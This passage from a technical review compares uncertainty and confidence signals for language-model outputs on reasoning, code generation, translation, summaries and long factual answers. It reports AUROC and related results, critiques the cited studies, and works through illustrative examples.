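Other work finds that token confidence is more informative near the end of a reasoning trace. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a small neural network on token confidence alone, without the question or the text. At every length tested, the network ranked traces better than the average confidence of the closing tokens. When it could read only 64 tokens at a time, it generally did best with tokens close to the answer.

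In *TrAC*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) kept each reasoning trace, appended "The final answer is", and had the model write its answer again. The new answer matched the original for 87.6% of correct traces but only 24.7% of incorrect ones. By the two-level formula above, this check alone would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.81. The match rate for incorrect traces is surprisingly low, since a model usually gives the same answer again when its finished reasoning is kept. Traces that broke off without an answer could explain part of this, if the test included them.

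The full method combines this check with token probabilities from the trace. Across five mathematics benchmarks and three model families, its average AUROC was 1.8% higher than that of agreement among eight samples, and the extra answer added only about 2% to the running time. The comparison isn't quite even, because only the full method learns from answers labelled right or wrong. Still, the result is promising for users who can generate only one long response and can read its token probabilities.

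### Length and wording

Trace length alone is still competitive with trace scores. In *U-Space* (2026), the median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks, although the lengths overlapped heavily. Althoubi found that length alone gave AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.965 on free-form mathematics, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice.

Much of this probably reflects the difficulty of the problem, since Mallappa measured lower AUROCs for length when comparing solutions to the same problem. Other signals can also partly reflect length. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" had an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but the AUROC fell to 0.474 after Althoubi removed the effect of length.

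According to Mallappa, the lowest-window score depends on trace length because token confidence drifts slowly. Within single competition solutions, the score fell by 0.74 as the trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. Shuffling the same tokens, which removes the slow drift, reduced the drop to 0.15.

Confidence also dropped sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens. The drop had the same shape in correct and incorrect solutions, and incorrect ones contained only slightly more of these words (6.7 per thousand tokens, against 5.8), so these drops are weak evidence of an error.

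The wording of a reasoning trace may be more informative in mathematics than in other subjects. *CoRA* (2026) predicted correctness from surface features of the text. For a Qwen2.5 model trained to align its confidence with its reasoning, the AUROC reached 0.741 on mathematics questions. Many of the results on medical and science questions were between 0.50 and 0.60.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

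All these AUROCs depend on whether the final answer is right, and bad reasoning can produce a right answer. A student who "simplifies" 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, the correct answer. If a model made the same mistake in all of ten samples, the samples would agree perfectly, the grader would mark them all correct, and the test would count the high confidence as a success. Two errors can also cancel out, and on multiple-choice questions a model can guess correctly after its derivation fails.

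Training doesn't necessarily remove such reasoning. Grünefeld and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning used for reasoning models explicitly rewards a correct answer, not a valid trace. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence that the final answer is correct than that the steps leading to it are valid.

When a model tries to prove a theorem, every attempt may end by declaring the theorem proved, so agreement on that conclusion gives no information about whether the steps are correct. Grouping whole proofs by meaning doesn't solve this, because two valid proofs can use entirely different ideas and a flawed proof can differ from a valid one by a single line.

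Stated confidence and trace scores can still be obtained for proofs, but testing them requires an expert, or software that checks proofs in a formal language, to label whether the whole argument is correct. None of the experiments above used such labels, so their results don't show how well any signal would separate sound proofs from flawed ones.

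## Which signal works best on code?

Researchers can label programs as correct or incorrect more reliably than most answers, because they can run a program against a test suite instead of comparing its wording with a reference, though a suite can miss a bug. Running programs also makes a new kind of confidence signal possible. If a model writes ten programs for one task, a researcher can run them and check whether they all do the same thing without knowing the right output.

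The first studies of code used signals designed for ordinary text. According to Bouchard and colleagues, a 2024 study by Spiess and colleagues found that token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence on generated code. Newer studies measure how well a signal ranks correct programs above incorrect ones. In several of them, agreement between programs works better than either signal, as long as the programs are compared by what they do.

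### Why comparing the text fails

A simplified version of a task from Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, shows the problem. The program receives a list of ages and must count those strictly greater than 60. Suppose a model writes these five programs:

| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| A | Loops over the list and adds 1 whenever `age > 60` |
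| B | Builds a new list of the ages above 60 and returns its length |
| C | Loops over the list and adds 1 whenever `age >= 60` |
| D | Builds a new list of the ages that are 60 or more and returns its length |
| E | Reads the first age, then loops as A does |

A and C differ by one character, but C is wrong whenever someone is exactly 60. A and B share little text but always return the same number. A measure of text overlap would therefore rate A as more similar to the faulty C than to the equivalent B.

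Embeddings can make the same mistake. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that find the largest number in a list with programs that find the smallest. The two kinds do opposite things but have almost the same structure, and an embedding model trained on code placed them in the same tight cluster.

Entailment classifiers fail too, because they put most programs in one group. When Bouchard and colleagues computed semantic entropy from those groups, its AUROC was 0.47 to 0.58 on Java and SQL. On Python it was 0.50 to 0.53 for four of the five models and 0.74 for the fifth. The classifier's probabilities were more informative than its groups. A score based on the estimated chance that two programs don't contradict each other reached 0.70 to 0.71 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL, perhaps because SQL queries read more like English.

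### Grouping programs by behaviour

Behavioural clustering avoids these problems by running the programs:

1. Sample several programs for the same task at a temperature above 0.
2. Choose a set of inputs.
3. Run every program on every input, in an isolated environment with a time limit.
4. Record each output, or the type of error if the program crashes.
5. Put programs with identical records in the same behavioural cluster.
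6. Compute agreement or entropy from the cluster sizes, as with answers grouped by meaning.

Here are the records of the five programs on three inputs:

| Program | [70, 30] | [60, 61] | Empty list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | Index error |

The behavioural clusters are A and B, C and D, and E alone. The entropy of this 2-2-1 split is 1.05 nats, and program A has an agreement of 0.4. The procedure never uses the correct outputs, so the split shows that the model is unsure but not that A and B are correct.

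If the second input is [59, 61] instead, all five programs return 1 for it, and no input contains the age at which A and B differ from C and D. The split therefore becomes 4-1, the entropy falls to 0.50, and the faulty program C has an agreement of 0.8. The model now looks much surer, even though the programs haven't changed.

Testing the programs on more inputs can split a behavioural cluster but never merge two, so the measured entropy cannot fall. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave identically on every input, so the clusters are always provisional.

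Crashes need a separate rule because simple grouping gives ten programs perfect agreement if they all crash on every input with the same error, even though none of them works. Ren and colleagues give programs with syntax errors no similarity to any other program. They don't count two timeouts as agreement, because one program may be stuck in an endless loop while the other is just slow, but they do count two crashes of the same type.

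### Where the inputs come from

Half of the inputs Ren and colleagues use are boundary values chosen by type, such as zero, −1, very large numbers and empty lists. A language model writes the other half as typical examples of the task. The model doesn't supply the expected outputs, so its mistakes about the right answer can't affect the clusters.

*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) starts from the benchmark's own test inputs and alters them at random. This gives its signal an advantage it wouldn't have in ordinary use, where someone with a good test suite could just run it. The paper therefore repeats the experiment with inputs generated from the function's signature and the task description. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the AUROC for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.844 to 0.787. The lower figure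 is the better guide to how the method would work on a new task.

The number of inputs mattered less. On 50 of the problems, going from 10 inputs to 1,000 brought no measurable gain. With three programs and three inputs per problem, the AUROC on the full benchmark was 0.783, although that test used the benchmark's inputs as a starting point. Covering the difficult cases seems to help more than adding inputs.

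Temperature also affects the result, as it does with ordinary answers. The AUROC for GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.779 at a temperature of 0.2 to 0.853 at 0.8.

### Programs that disagree only a little

Plain entropy treats two programs that differ on one input in a hundred like two that differ on all of them. He and colleagues measure the distance between clusters $i$ and $j$ instead:

$$d_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\delta_k$$

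For each input, $\delta_k$ is 0 if the outputs match and 1 if they differ or if only one program crashes. If both crash, it is 0.8 for different errors and 0.6 for the same error. In the example, the clusters of A and C differ on one of the three inputs, so their distance is 1/3. The distance from A to E is also 1/3, and from C to E it is 2/3.

If $p_i$ is the share of programs in cluster $i$, and $c$ is the cluster of the program that the user sees, the uncertainty of that program is

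$$\sum_{i\neq c}p_i\,d_{ci}$$

This gives 0.20 for A, 0.27 for C and 0.40 for E. A and C have the same agreement, since each belongs to a cluster of two, but A has the better score because E agrees with it on the list [60, 61]. The score can therefore break some of the ties that limit agreement. A second version averages the distances over all pairs of clusters to give one score for the whole task.

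With four models on LiveCodeBench, the score for the displayed program had AUROCs from 0.808 to 0.844, while three older methods, including one that also runs the programs, scored between 0.534 and 0.739. The advantage is large, but the three methods didn't include plain entropy over the same behavioural clusters, so it isn't clear how much the distances add to the clustering. One older method also has exactly the same AUROC and correlations for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which is suspicious because GPT-4o-mini solved 49% of the problems and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 31%. An error in either model's results wouldn't affect those for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.808) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.825).

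Ren and colleagues treat the programs as a graph in which the link between two programs is the share of inputs on which they behave identically. If $W$ is the matrix of these shares for $N$ programs, and $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $W/N$, the uncertainty is

$$U=-\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_k\lambda_k\ln\lambda_k$$

When separate clusters never agree on any input, the eigenvalues are the clusters' shares of the programs, and $U$ equals ordinary entropy divided by its maximum. Partial agreement between clusters lowers $U$. For the five programs, $U$ is 0.45, while ordinary entropy divided by its maximum is 0.66.

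Ren and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.85 on several benchmarks, but these measure something different from the AUROCs in the other studies. They sampled 100 programs per task and counted the task as solved if at least one passed the tests. A task with one working program and 99 broken ones therefore counts as solved, even though a user given one of those programs would almost certainly get a broken one.

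### Searching for a difference automatically

Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, so it doesn't need a list of inputs. It works out which conditions lead a program along each path, then searches for a value that makes two programs behave differently. On the programs that count ages, it could find that A and C differ at 60 without being given that age.

Sharma and David used this method to group five programs per problem. They searched for a counterexample for up to ten seconds per pair and treated the two programs as equivalent if they found none. The search is more likely to run out of time on complicated programs, so programs that behave differently may end up in the same cluster, which would make the model's measured confidence too high.

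The experiments used two old models, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and the 6-billion-parameter CodeGen, and the results are correlations instead of AUROCs. On the easy LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-3.5's entropy correlated at −0.56 with the share of tests that its top program passed. Weighting programs equally instead of by their token probabilities made little difference (−0.51). The correlation was only −0.04 when an entailment classifier grouped the programs, so the better grouping method accounts for almost all of the signal.

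Two details make the paper's other figures hard to interpret. Its entropy formula adds up $-\log p$ over the clusters without weighting each one by its probability. In one example, CodeGen's three programs have probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001, and the formula gives 7.4, while ordinary entropy would be almost zero. The paper also reports only 0.01% false positives with a threshold on entropy. The accuracy and false negatives in the same table leave about 1% to 2% for false positives, which is more plausible for a benchmark of 831 problems.

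Running the programs has done best in later comparisons. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, grouped programs in five ways and correlated the resulting entropy with correctness. Running the programs on inputs written by a model gave the strongest correlation for all four models shown. Symbolic execution gave a much weaker correlation, even with 30 seconds per pair. It often ran out of time on complex programs, and it tried impossible inputs, such as a negative length for a list, which can separate programs that behave identically on every valid input.

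### A model that judges equivalence

Some programs are hard to run, for example because they need a private database. Instead of running them, Bouchard and colleagues ask a language model whether two programs would produce the same outputs for the same inputs. They group the programs judged equivalent and call the entropy of these groups functional entropy. They also test two simpler scores based on the same judgments: the share of samples judged equivalent to the program being graded, and the number of groups.

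The study covers 1,711 problems: 1,055 in Python from LiveCodeBench, 386 basic ones in Java, and 270 database queries in SQL. Five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three versions of Gemini 2.5) each wrote one program per problem at a temperature of 0 for grading, and ten more at a temperature of 1 for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged equivalence. These are the AUROCs averaged over the five models:

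| Signal | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 0.851 | 0.674 | 0.756 |
| P(True) | 0.798 | 0.604 | 0.719 |
| Overlap in text and structure (CodeBLEU) | 0.783 | 0.672 | not available |
| Minimum token probability | 0.752 | 0.641 | 0.644 |
| Normalised sequence probability | 0.704 | 0.597 | 0.613 |
| Stated confidence | 0.703 | 0.595 | 0.641 |

On Python, the three scores based on judged equivalence were strong with every model (AUROC 0.83 to 0.87). Normalised sequence probability ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 and stated confidence from 0.60 to 0.80. The averages of these two signals were almost equal to each other on both Python and Java, so token probabilities did not show the advantage in ranking here that Spiess and colleagues found in calibration.

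Judged equivalence had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language, counting the best of its three scores in each. One of those scores, functional entropy, beat every signal other than the three equivalence scores in nine combinations and tied in one. The four combinations where another signal beat judged equivalence were two on SQL and two on Java. P(True) had the highest AUROC in both SQL cases, most clearly with GPT-4o, where it reached 0.82 and the best equivalence score reached 0.78. P(True) needs no extra programs, but its AUROC on Java was only 0.53 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

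Among the scores computed from the program's own token probabilities, the entropy at the most uncertain token performed best in 12 of the 15 combinations. Scores that average over the whole program did worse, as one would expect if a single wrong token can break the program. P(True), which also needs only one program, beat this entropy score in nine combinations.

### Why Java looks harder

Every signal did poorly on Java. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's rigid boilerplate leaves less variety among the sampled programs. That may be part of the reason, but He and colleagues found little difference between languages when they gave GPT-4o-mini the same tasks in each. Their distance score had an AUROC of 0.757 in Python, 0.745 in Java and 0.804 in C++.

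The Java benchmark itself may be a bigger cause. All five models solved between 48% and 57% of its problems, even though their accuracy on the Python contest problems ranged from 51% to 91%. Strangely, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the contest problems but failed nearly half of the basic Java tasks. If many of those failures come from vague task descriptions or faults in the translated tests, a model can write the same sensible program every time and still be marked wrong, and no confidence signal could reliably detect such errors.

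### Can the judge be trusted?

The instructions for Python and Java tell the judge to accept "minor variations in edge case handling" as equivalent, so it could merge programs A and C, which differ only in how they treat someone aged 60. Edge cases like this often decide whether a program passes its tests.

The judge rarely grouped programs that behaved differently. Bouchard and colleagues ran the grouped Python programs from their most and least accurate models on test inputs. In 96% of the groups with more than one program, all the programs gave identical outputs. The judge made the opposite mistake more often, separating 10% to 18% of the programs whose outputs matched. This makes a model's confidence look lower than it is, but it worsens the ranking of answers only if it happens more often to right answers than to wrong ones.

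The choice of judge had a modest effect. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with the smaller Flash-Lite changed the AUROCs by less than 0.02, while replacing it with GPT-4o-mini lowered them by up to 0.065. Using five extra programs instead of ten usually lowered the AUROCs by only 0.01 to 0.02.

He and colleagues got much worse results from a similar method. As a baseline for their distance score, they also asked a language model to group the programs, and the resulting semantic entropy had AUROCs of only 0.605 to 0.687 on LiveCodeBench. With GPT-4o-mini, which both studies tested, the AUROC was 0.607, compared with 0.859 for functional entropy. The two studies used different temperatures and may have used different judges, instructions and versions of the benchmark. Even so, the gap is large, and it means that the good results for judged equivalence depend on implementation details.

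When He and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini's programs instead, their score reached 0.844, close to the 0.859 obtained when a judge assessed whether the programs were equivalent. A well-instructed judge may therefore do about as well as running the programs on ten inputs. Bouchard and colleagues recommend running programs wherever reliable tests and a safe environment exist, and using the judge otherwise.

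### Tests written by the model

A model can also write tests for its own program. Each test pairs an input with the output the model predicts, and the confidence score is the share of tests that the program passes. This requires only one program, but the predicted outputs can be wrong. If the model wrongly included 60 in "strictly greater than 60" when it wrote program C, it may well do the same in a test and predict 2 for the list [60, 61]. C would then pass the test, and the correct program A would fail it.

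*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) tested this signal with ten tests per problem on five open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters. The problems came from four Python benchmarks, and the official test suites, which the models never saw, supplied the correctness labels. The study compared self-written tests with several other signals:

| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Clustering by symbolic execution | 0.596 |
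| Entropy of the five most uncertain tokens | 0.655 |
| Agreement among ten plans in plain English | 0.674 |
| Best borrowed method for each model | 0.696 |
| Self-written tests | 0.752 |
| Weighted mix of tests, plans and token entropy | 0.776 |

The 0.696 baseline is demanding because it uses whichever existing method worked best for each model. No single existing method averaged more than 0.680. Self-written tests beat the baseline by almost six points, and adding the plans and token entropy raised the AUROC by another two. On one benchmark with Qwen3-Coder-30B, removing the tests from the combination lowered the AUROC by 13 points, while removing either of the other two signals lowered it by less than one.

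The paper states that the mix was best or tied for best on every model and dataset, but its tables show this for AUROC in only 11 of 20 cases. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2, for example, self-written tests alone scored 0.861 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, while the mix scored 0.842. Small differences on HumanEval mean little, though, because the stronger models get so few problems wrong (Qwen3-Coder-30B failed only about nine).

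The comparison also leaves out methods that run the sampled programs and group them by behaviour. It therefore shows that self-written tests work better than token scores and text-based agreement, but not whether they work better than the strongest sampling-based methods.

Agreement among plans is meant to separate the model's approach to a problem from how it writes the code. The model writes ten plans, each describing its solution in six to ten numbered steps without code, and the score measures how much their wording overlaps. Comparing the text of plans has some of the same weaknesses as comparing the text of programs, since two plans can describe the same algorithm in different words. That may be why the score was only moderately useful on its own.

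### Code and comments

Generated programs usually contain comments, which explain the code to human readers and have no effect when the program runs. With Qwen3-14B, *Code Is More Than Text* measured the entropy of the five most uncertain tokens separately for each part of the text:

| Tokens scored | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Code and comments | 0.728 |
| Code only | 0.716 |
| Comments only | 0.375 |

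An AUROC of 0.375 means that programs whose comments had higher confidence scores were more often wrong. Fluent, predictable comments are no reason to trust the code beneath them, at least with this model. But leaving the comments out didn't help, since scoring all the tokens worked slightly better than scoring the code alone.

The paper also recommends this token score as a low-compute signal because, with Qwen3-14B, it matched the best method that samples several programs and took less than a third of the time. The score did worse on the other four models, where its AUROC averaged 0.637 and was 0.588 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

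### Asking a second model

Behavioural clustering depends on wrong programs disagreeing with one another. *UCoder* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relies on this assumption to choose training examples without an answer key. If two wrong programs give the same result on one test with probability $p$, and the tests are independent, they match on all $T$ tests with probability $p^T$. Even if $p$ is 0.9, the chance of matching on 100 tests is about 1 in 40,000.

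This signal is less reliable when the programs' errors aren't independent. Programs C and D are based on the same misunderstanding, so they give the same result on every test, no matter how many are run. To measure how common this is, Wei and colleagues sampled six programs for each easy LiveCodeBench problem and looked at the problems where at least three were wrong. At least five of the six programs behaved identically in 49% of those problems for Qwen3-8B and 31% for GLM4-9B. When three of the six programs came from each model, the share fell to 6%.

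They therefore compute the entropy over programs from two models together. With equal numbers of programs from each, this equals the average entropy of the two models plus a term for how much they disagree:

$$H_{\text{mixed}}=\tfrac12(H_1+H_2)+\text{JSD}$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. If each model's programs always behave the same way, but the two models' programs behave differently from each other, $H_1$ and $H_2$ are both zero. Either model alone would then seem certain, but the mixed entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

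The mixed entropy was much better at selecting programs under a strict limit on errors. Wei and colleagues set each threshold so that it accepted only 5% of the failing programs and then counted how many of the passing programs it accepted:

| Main model | Programs from the main model only | Programs from two models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 18% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 41% | 60% |

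These gains are large, but part of them may come from better programs rather than a better signal. The system outputs a program from the largest cluster. With two models, that program can differ from the one the main model would have produced alone, so the two columns are based on different sets of answers.

The benefit of mixing two models' signals also looks smaller in the correlations with correctness than in the main comparison. Adding GLM4-9B to Qwen3-8B strengthened the correlation from −0.674 to −0.740, but GLM4-9B alone had −0.737. For gpt-oss-120b, adding the smaller gpt-oss-20b made almost no difference. Pairing models from different families helped more than pairing models within a family, presumably because related models make more of the same mistakes. A mixed signal also includes information from a second model, so it measures something slightly different from the first model's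 own confidence.

### Larger projects and coding agents

All of these results come from short, self-contained programs or queries. Bouchard and colleagues list multi-file projects and agents that revise and run code over many turns as untested. *Code Is More Than Text* leaves refactoring and multi-file edits to future work. Ren and colleagues (October 2026) also test bug repair and translation between programming languages, but only on small programs.

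The closest to a larger test is He and colleagues' experiment on BigCodeBench. They call the benchmark "repository-scale", but Wu and colleagues describe it only as completing functions that have broader context and use existing libraries. Its tasks often allow several valid outputs, so two correct programs can produce different records and end up in separate clusters. He and colleagues therefore grouped programs by which conditions in the specification they met. The AUROC for GPT-4o-mini was 0.668, well below its 0.844 on LiveCodeBench.

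Larger tasks would probably make every step of behavioural clustering harder. A change to a large project may alter a database, a web page or the behaviour of other files instead of just returning a number, so a researcher has to decide which effects to record. Two good solutions may also differ in ways that don't matter, such as the names of new functions, and then no input works for both. The project's existing tests could serve as shared inputs, but they rarely cover the feature the agent is adding.

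Agents raise a further problem because each step depends on the earlier ones. An agent that misreads a bug report may write a consistent fix for the wrong problem, and tests that the fix passes. Token probabilities from the final edit would then depend on the mistaken plan, just as the probability of a final answer depends on the reasoning before it. Sampling several whole runs could reveal uncertainty about the plan, but long runs take a lot of time and compute to repeat, and each one needs its own copy of the project.

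## Which signal works best on translation, summaries and long answers?

A single correctness label doesn't suit a text that can be partly right. A translation can have one bad word in forty, and a biography can be right about someone's career but wrong about where they died. If an evaluator counts every flawed text as wrong, there may be almost no right ones left to rank. If the evaluator counts a text as right when its quality score passes a threshold, the AUROC depends on the threshold. Vashurin and colleagues complain that researchers have chosen these thresholds quite arbitrarily, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

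Some studies therefore score quality on a scale and test whether texts with higher confidence also have higher quality. Others split each text into words or claims and label each one as correct or incorrect.

### Ranking when quality is graded

Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same texts, one by confidence and one by quality. For $n$ texts without ties, Spearman's version is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

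where $d_i$ is the difference between text $i$'s places in the two orderings. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The prediction rejection ratio measures how much quality improves when a system withholds its least confident texts, which rank correlation doesn't show. The ratio is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. It is calculated from an area, which for a short list is the average quality of the remaining texts, averaged over every step as an evaluator removes texts one at a time, starting with the least confident.

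Take four summaries with quality scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The area is 0.758 for the perfect order and 0.6, on average, for a random one. Each order below swaps one pair of neighbours:

| Order, most confident first | Rank correlation | Area | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.746 | 0.92 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.79 |
| 0.7, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.708 | 0.68 |

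The rank correlation is the same for all three orders. The ratio penalises the middle order more than the top one because the middle order swaps summaries that differ more in quality. It penalises the bottom order most because that swap changes which summary is left when only one remains, so the average quality at that step changes by the full 0.2. In the middle order, the difference of 0.4 is averaged over the three summaries that remain when the swap has its effect.

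### Summaries

Both measures still need a quality score, and the choice of score can reverse the result. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, tested 14 confidence methods against 31 quality measures on summaries of emails, news articles and dialogues. These are some of the prediction rejection ratios for Llama 2's summaries of 1,906 emails:

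| Quality measure | Sequence probability | Mean token entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with a reference (ROUGE-L) | 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Factual consistency, by UniEval | 0.14 | 0.10 | −0.38 |
| Factual consistency, by SummaC | −0.13 | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Average of all 31 measures | −0.05 | 0.06 | −0.13 |

UniEval and SummaC are both meant to measure whether a summary agrees with its source. Sequence probability does better than a random order under one measure but worse under the other, and the reverse is true of P(True). On 100 dialogue summaries that people had rated, He and colleagues found that the methods struggled to beat a random order. The models are old, but the problem with the quality measures doesn't depend on the model.

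Agreement between samples has done better than token probabilities on summaries. Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBA UQ*, sampled 30 summaries of each dialogue in the SamSum dataset, five at each of six temperatures, and scored those from the three lower temperatures. Their similarity measure is the share of words that two summaries have in common. The table gives AUROCs:

| Signal | Llama 3.3 70B | Granite 3.1 8B |
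|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| P(True) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average similarity to the other samples | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Classifier trained on the similarities | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The correctness labels may favour signals based on agreement between samples. A summary counted as correct if its ROUGE-L overlap with a reference passed 0.3, so unusual wording could make a good summary look both wrong and uncertain. But Vashurin and colleagues also found that methods based on several samples did best on BBC news summaries, even when another model judged quality by meaning. Most scores based on token probabilities ranked those summaries no better than random order, or worse. None of these three studies had the models state a confidence number for their summaries.

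### Why length matters more in longer texts

On the shortest factual answers, sequence probability did better than average similarity. Vashurin and colleagues also report the prediction rejection ratio for longer outputs, pooled over question answering, mathematics, translation and summaries:

| Signal | 25–85 characters | 86–138 | 139–210 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
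| Geometric mean | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Average similarity, by entailment | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Average similarity declines little until the group with the longest answers, while sequence probability's score falls by more than half. The mix of tasks also changes from column to column, so length may not explain the whole decline.

Length distorts sequence probability most in these tasks because output length varies so much. Trivia answers may differ by a few tokens, but one translation may have ten tokens and the next forty. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the ten-token translation has a sequence probability of 0.35. At 0.95 per token, the forty-token translation has a sequence probability of only 0.13, even though the model gave each of its tokens a higher probability.

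*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* measured this effect by fitting straight lines to rescaled scores and lengths. For Llama 3.1 8B's translations from German to English, uncertainty based on sequence probability rose with length (a slope of 0.445). Perplexity, which is normalised for length, had a slope of −0.076, so the normalisation slightly overcorrected and made longer translations appear more certain. Translation quality, as scored by the evaluation model COMET, hardly changed with length (a slope of −0.027).

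The proposed repair subtracts the fitted line from each uncertainty score $u(y)$:

$$u_{\text{corrected}}(y)=u(y)-(\alpha\,|y|+\beta)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the text, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from earlier outputs, which need no quality labels. On average across eight translation datasets and three models, the correction raised the prediction rejection ratio of sequence probability by 0.09 to 0.18, depending on the quality measure. It made almost no difference to a score based on similarity between samples, which had little length bias to remove.

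The correction assumes that long translations are as good as short ones. On another set of German sentences, translation quality, as measured by COMET, fell with length for all three models, with slopes from −0.15 to −0.18, so removing the whole length trend may discard some useful information. Longer news summaries tended to be slightly better. For summaries, the researchers used labelled examples to restore the part of the trend that reflected quality, and sequence probability gained only 0.03.

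### Finding the wrong words in a translation

The best signal for whole translations also depends on the quality measure. For French and German sentences translated into English, Vashurin and colleagues found that no signal was clearly best by COMET score, but agreement methods based on entailment were clearly best when another model compared the translation's meaning with a reference.

Human labels on individual words make that choice unnecessary. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) uses translations from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese in which annotators had marked every minor or major error, and it treats every token in a marked stretch as wrong. The study covers two models, Aya23 (35 billion parameters) and Llama3-70B, with 634 translations for each combination of language and model, 100 for tuning and 534 for testing.

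The researchers compared the probability and entropy of each token with several kinds of stated confidence. They asked the model to list doubtful phrases, or to rate one word at a time with a number or in words such as "fairly certain". They made these requests in a separate prompt, without telling the model that the translation was its own.

The table shows averages across the five languages. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that the method flags. Perfect detection would score 1. Random flagging scored 0.04 for Aya23 and 0.06 for Llama3-70B.

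| Signal | F1, Aya23 | F1, Llama3-70B | AUROC, Aya23 | AUROC, Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Token entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Stated number for each word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Stated phrase for each word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| List of doubtful phrases | 0.12 | 0.14 | not available | not available |

Token entropy had the highest or joint highest AUROC for Aya23 in all five languages. But for Llama3-70B, the stated confidence for each word beat entropy in all five, by one to seven points. The evidence is stronger for the Llama3-70B result than for the Aya23 result. On F1, stated confidence was significantly better than both token signals in five of the ten combinations of language and model, and neither token signal was ever significantly better than all the stated signals.

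All these signals are weak, though. Checking only the flagged words would miss many errors and include many correct words. Rating every word also takes many tokens. With Aya23, the prompts for rating one Czech translation averaged about 6,800 tokens. Asking for a list of doubtful phrases instead took 131 and did nearly as well on F1.

One example shows why token probabilities go wrong in translation. A model translating "Plougheth mine feeldes" into Russian wrote that the fields were being irrigated. The first token was correct but had a probability of only 0.086, presumably because a Russian sentence could open in several other ways. The wrong verb took four tokens. Its first token had a probability of 0.174, but the other three were near 0.9 because the start of the word left little doubt about how to finish it. Ranking the seven tokens by probability gives an AUROC of 0.17. The model's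 stated confidence was "very certain" for all the correct tokens and "very uncertain" for all the wrong ones. Marashian and colleagues chose this case to illustrate disagreement between the signals, so it isn't typical. But the two kinds of signal did disagree widely, with average rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.17.

### Splitting an answer into claims

In a long factual answer, the natural pieces to label are claims. Checking them against further samples takes four steps:

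1. A language model splits the answer into short claims that make sense on their own.
2. The answering model writes several more answers to the same prompt.
3. An entailment classifier estimates, for each claim, how strongly each new answer supports it.
4. The average support is the claim's confidence, and the claims are ranked by it.

For a claim $s$ and further answers $y_1,\dots,y_m$, with $p_e(y_j,s)$ as the probability that $y_j$ entails $s$, the score is

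$$c(s)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_e(y_j,s)$$

Suppose a model writes this about an invented person: "Marta Lind was a Swedish chemist. She was born in 1921, studied in Uppsala and died in Oslo." She actually died in Stockholm. The model then writes ten more biographies.

| Claim | Correct? | Biographies that support it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a Swedish chemist | Yes | 10 | 1.0 |
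| She studied in Uppsala | Yes | 9 | 0.9 |
| She was born in 1921 | Yes | 8 | 0.8 |
| She died in Oslo | No | 3 | 0.3 |

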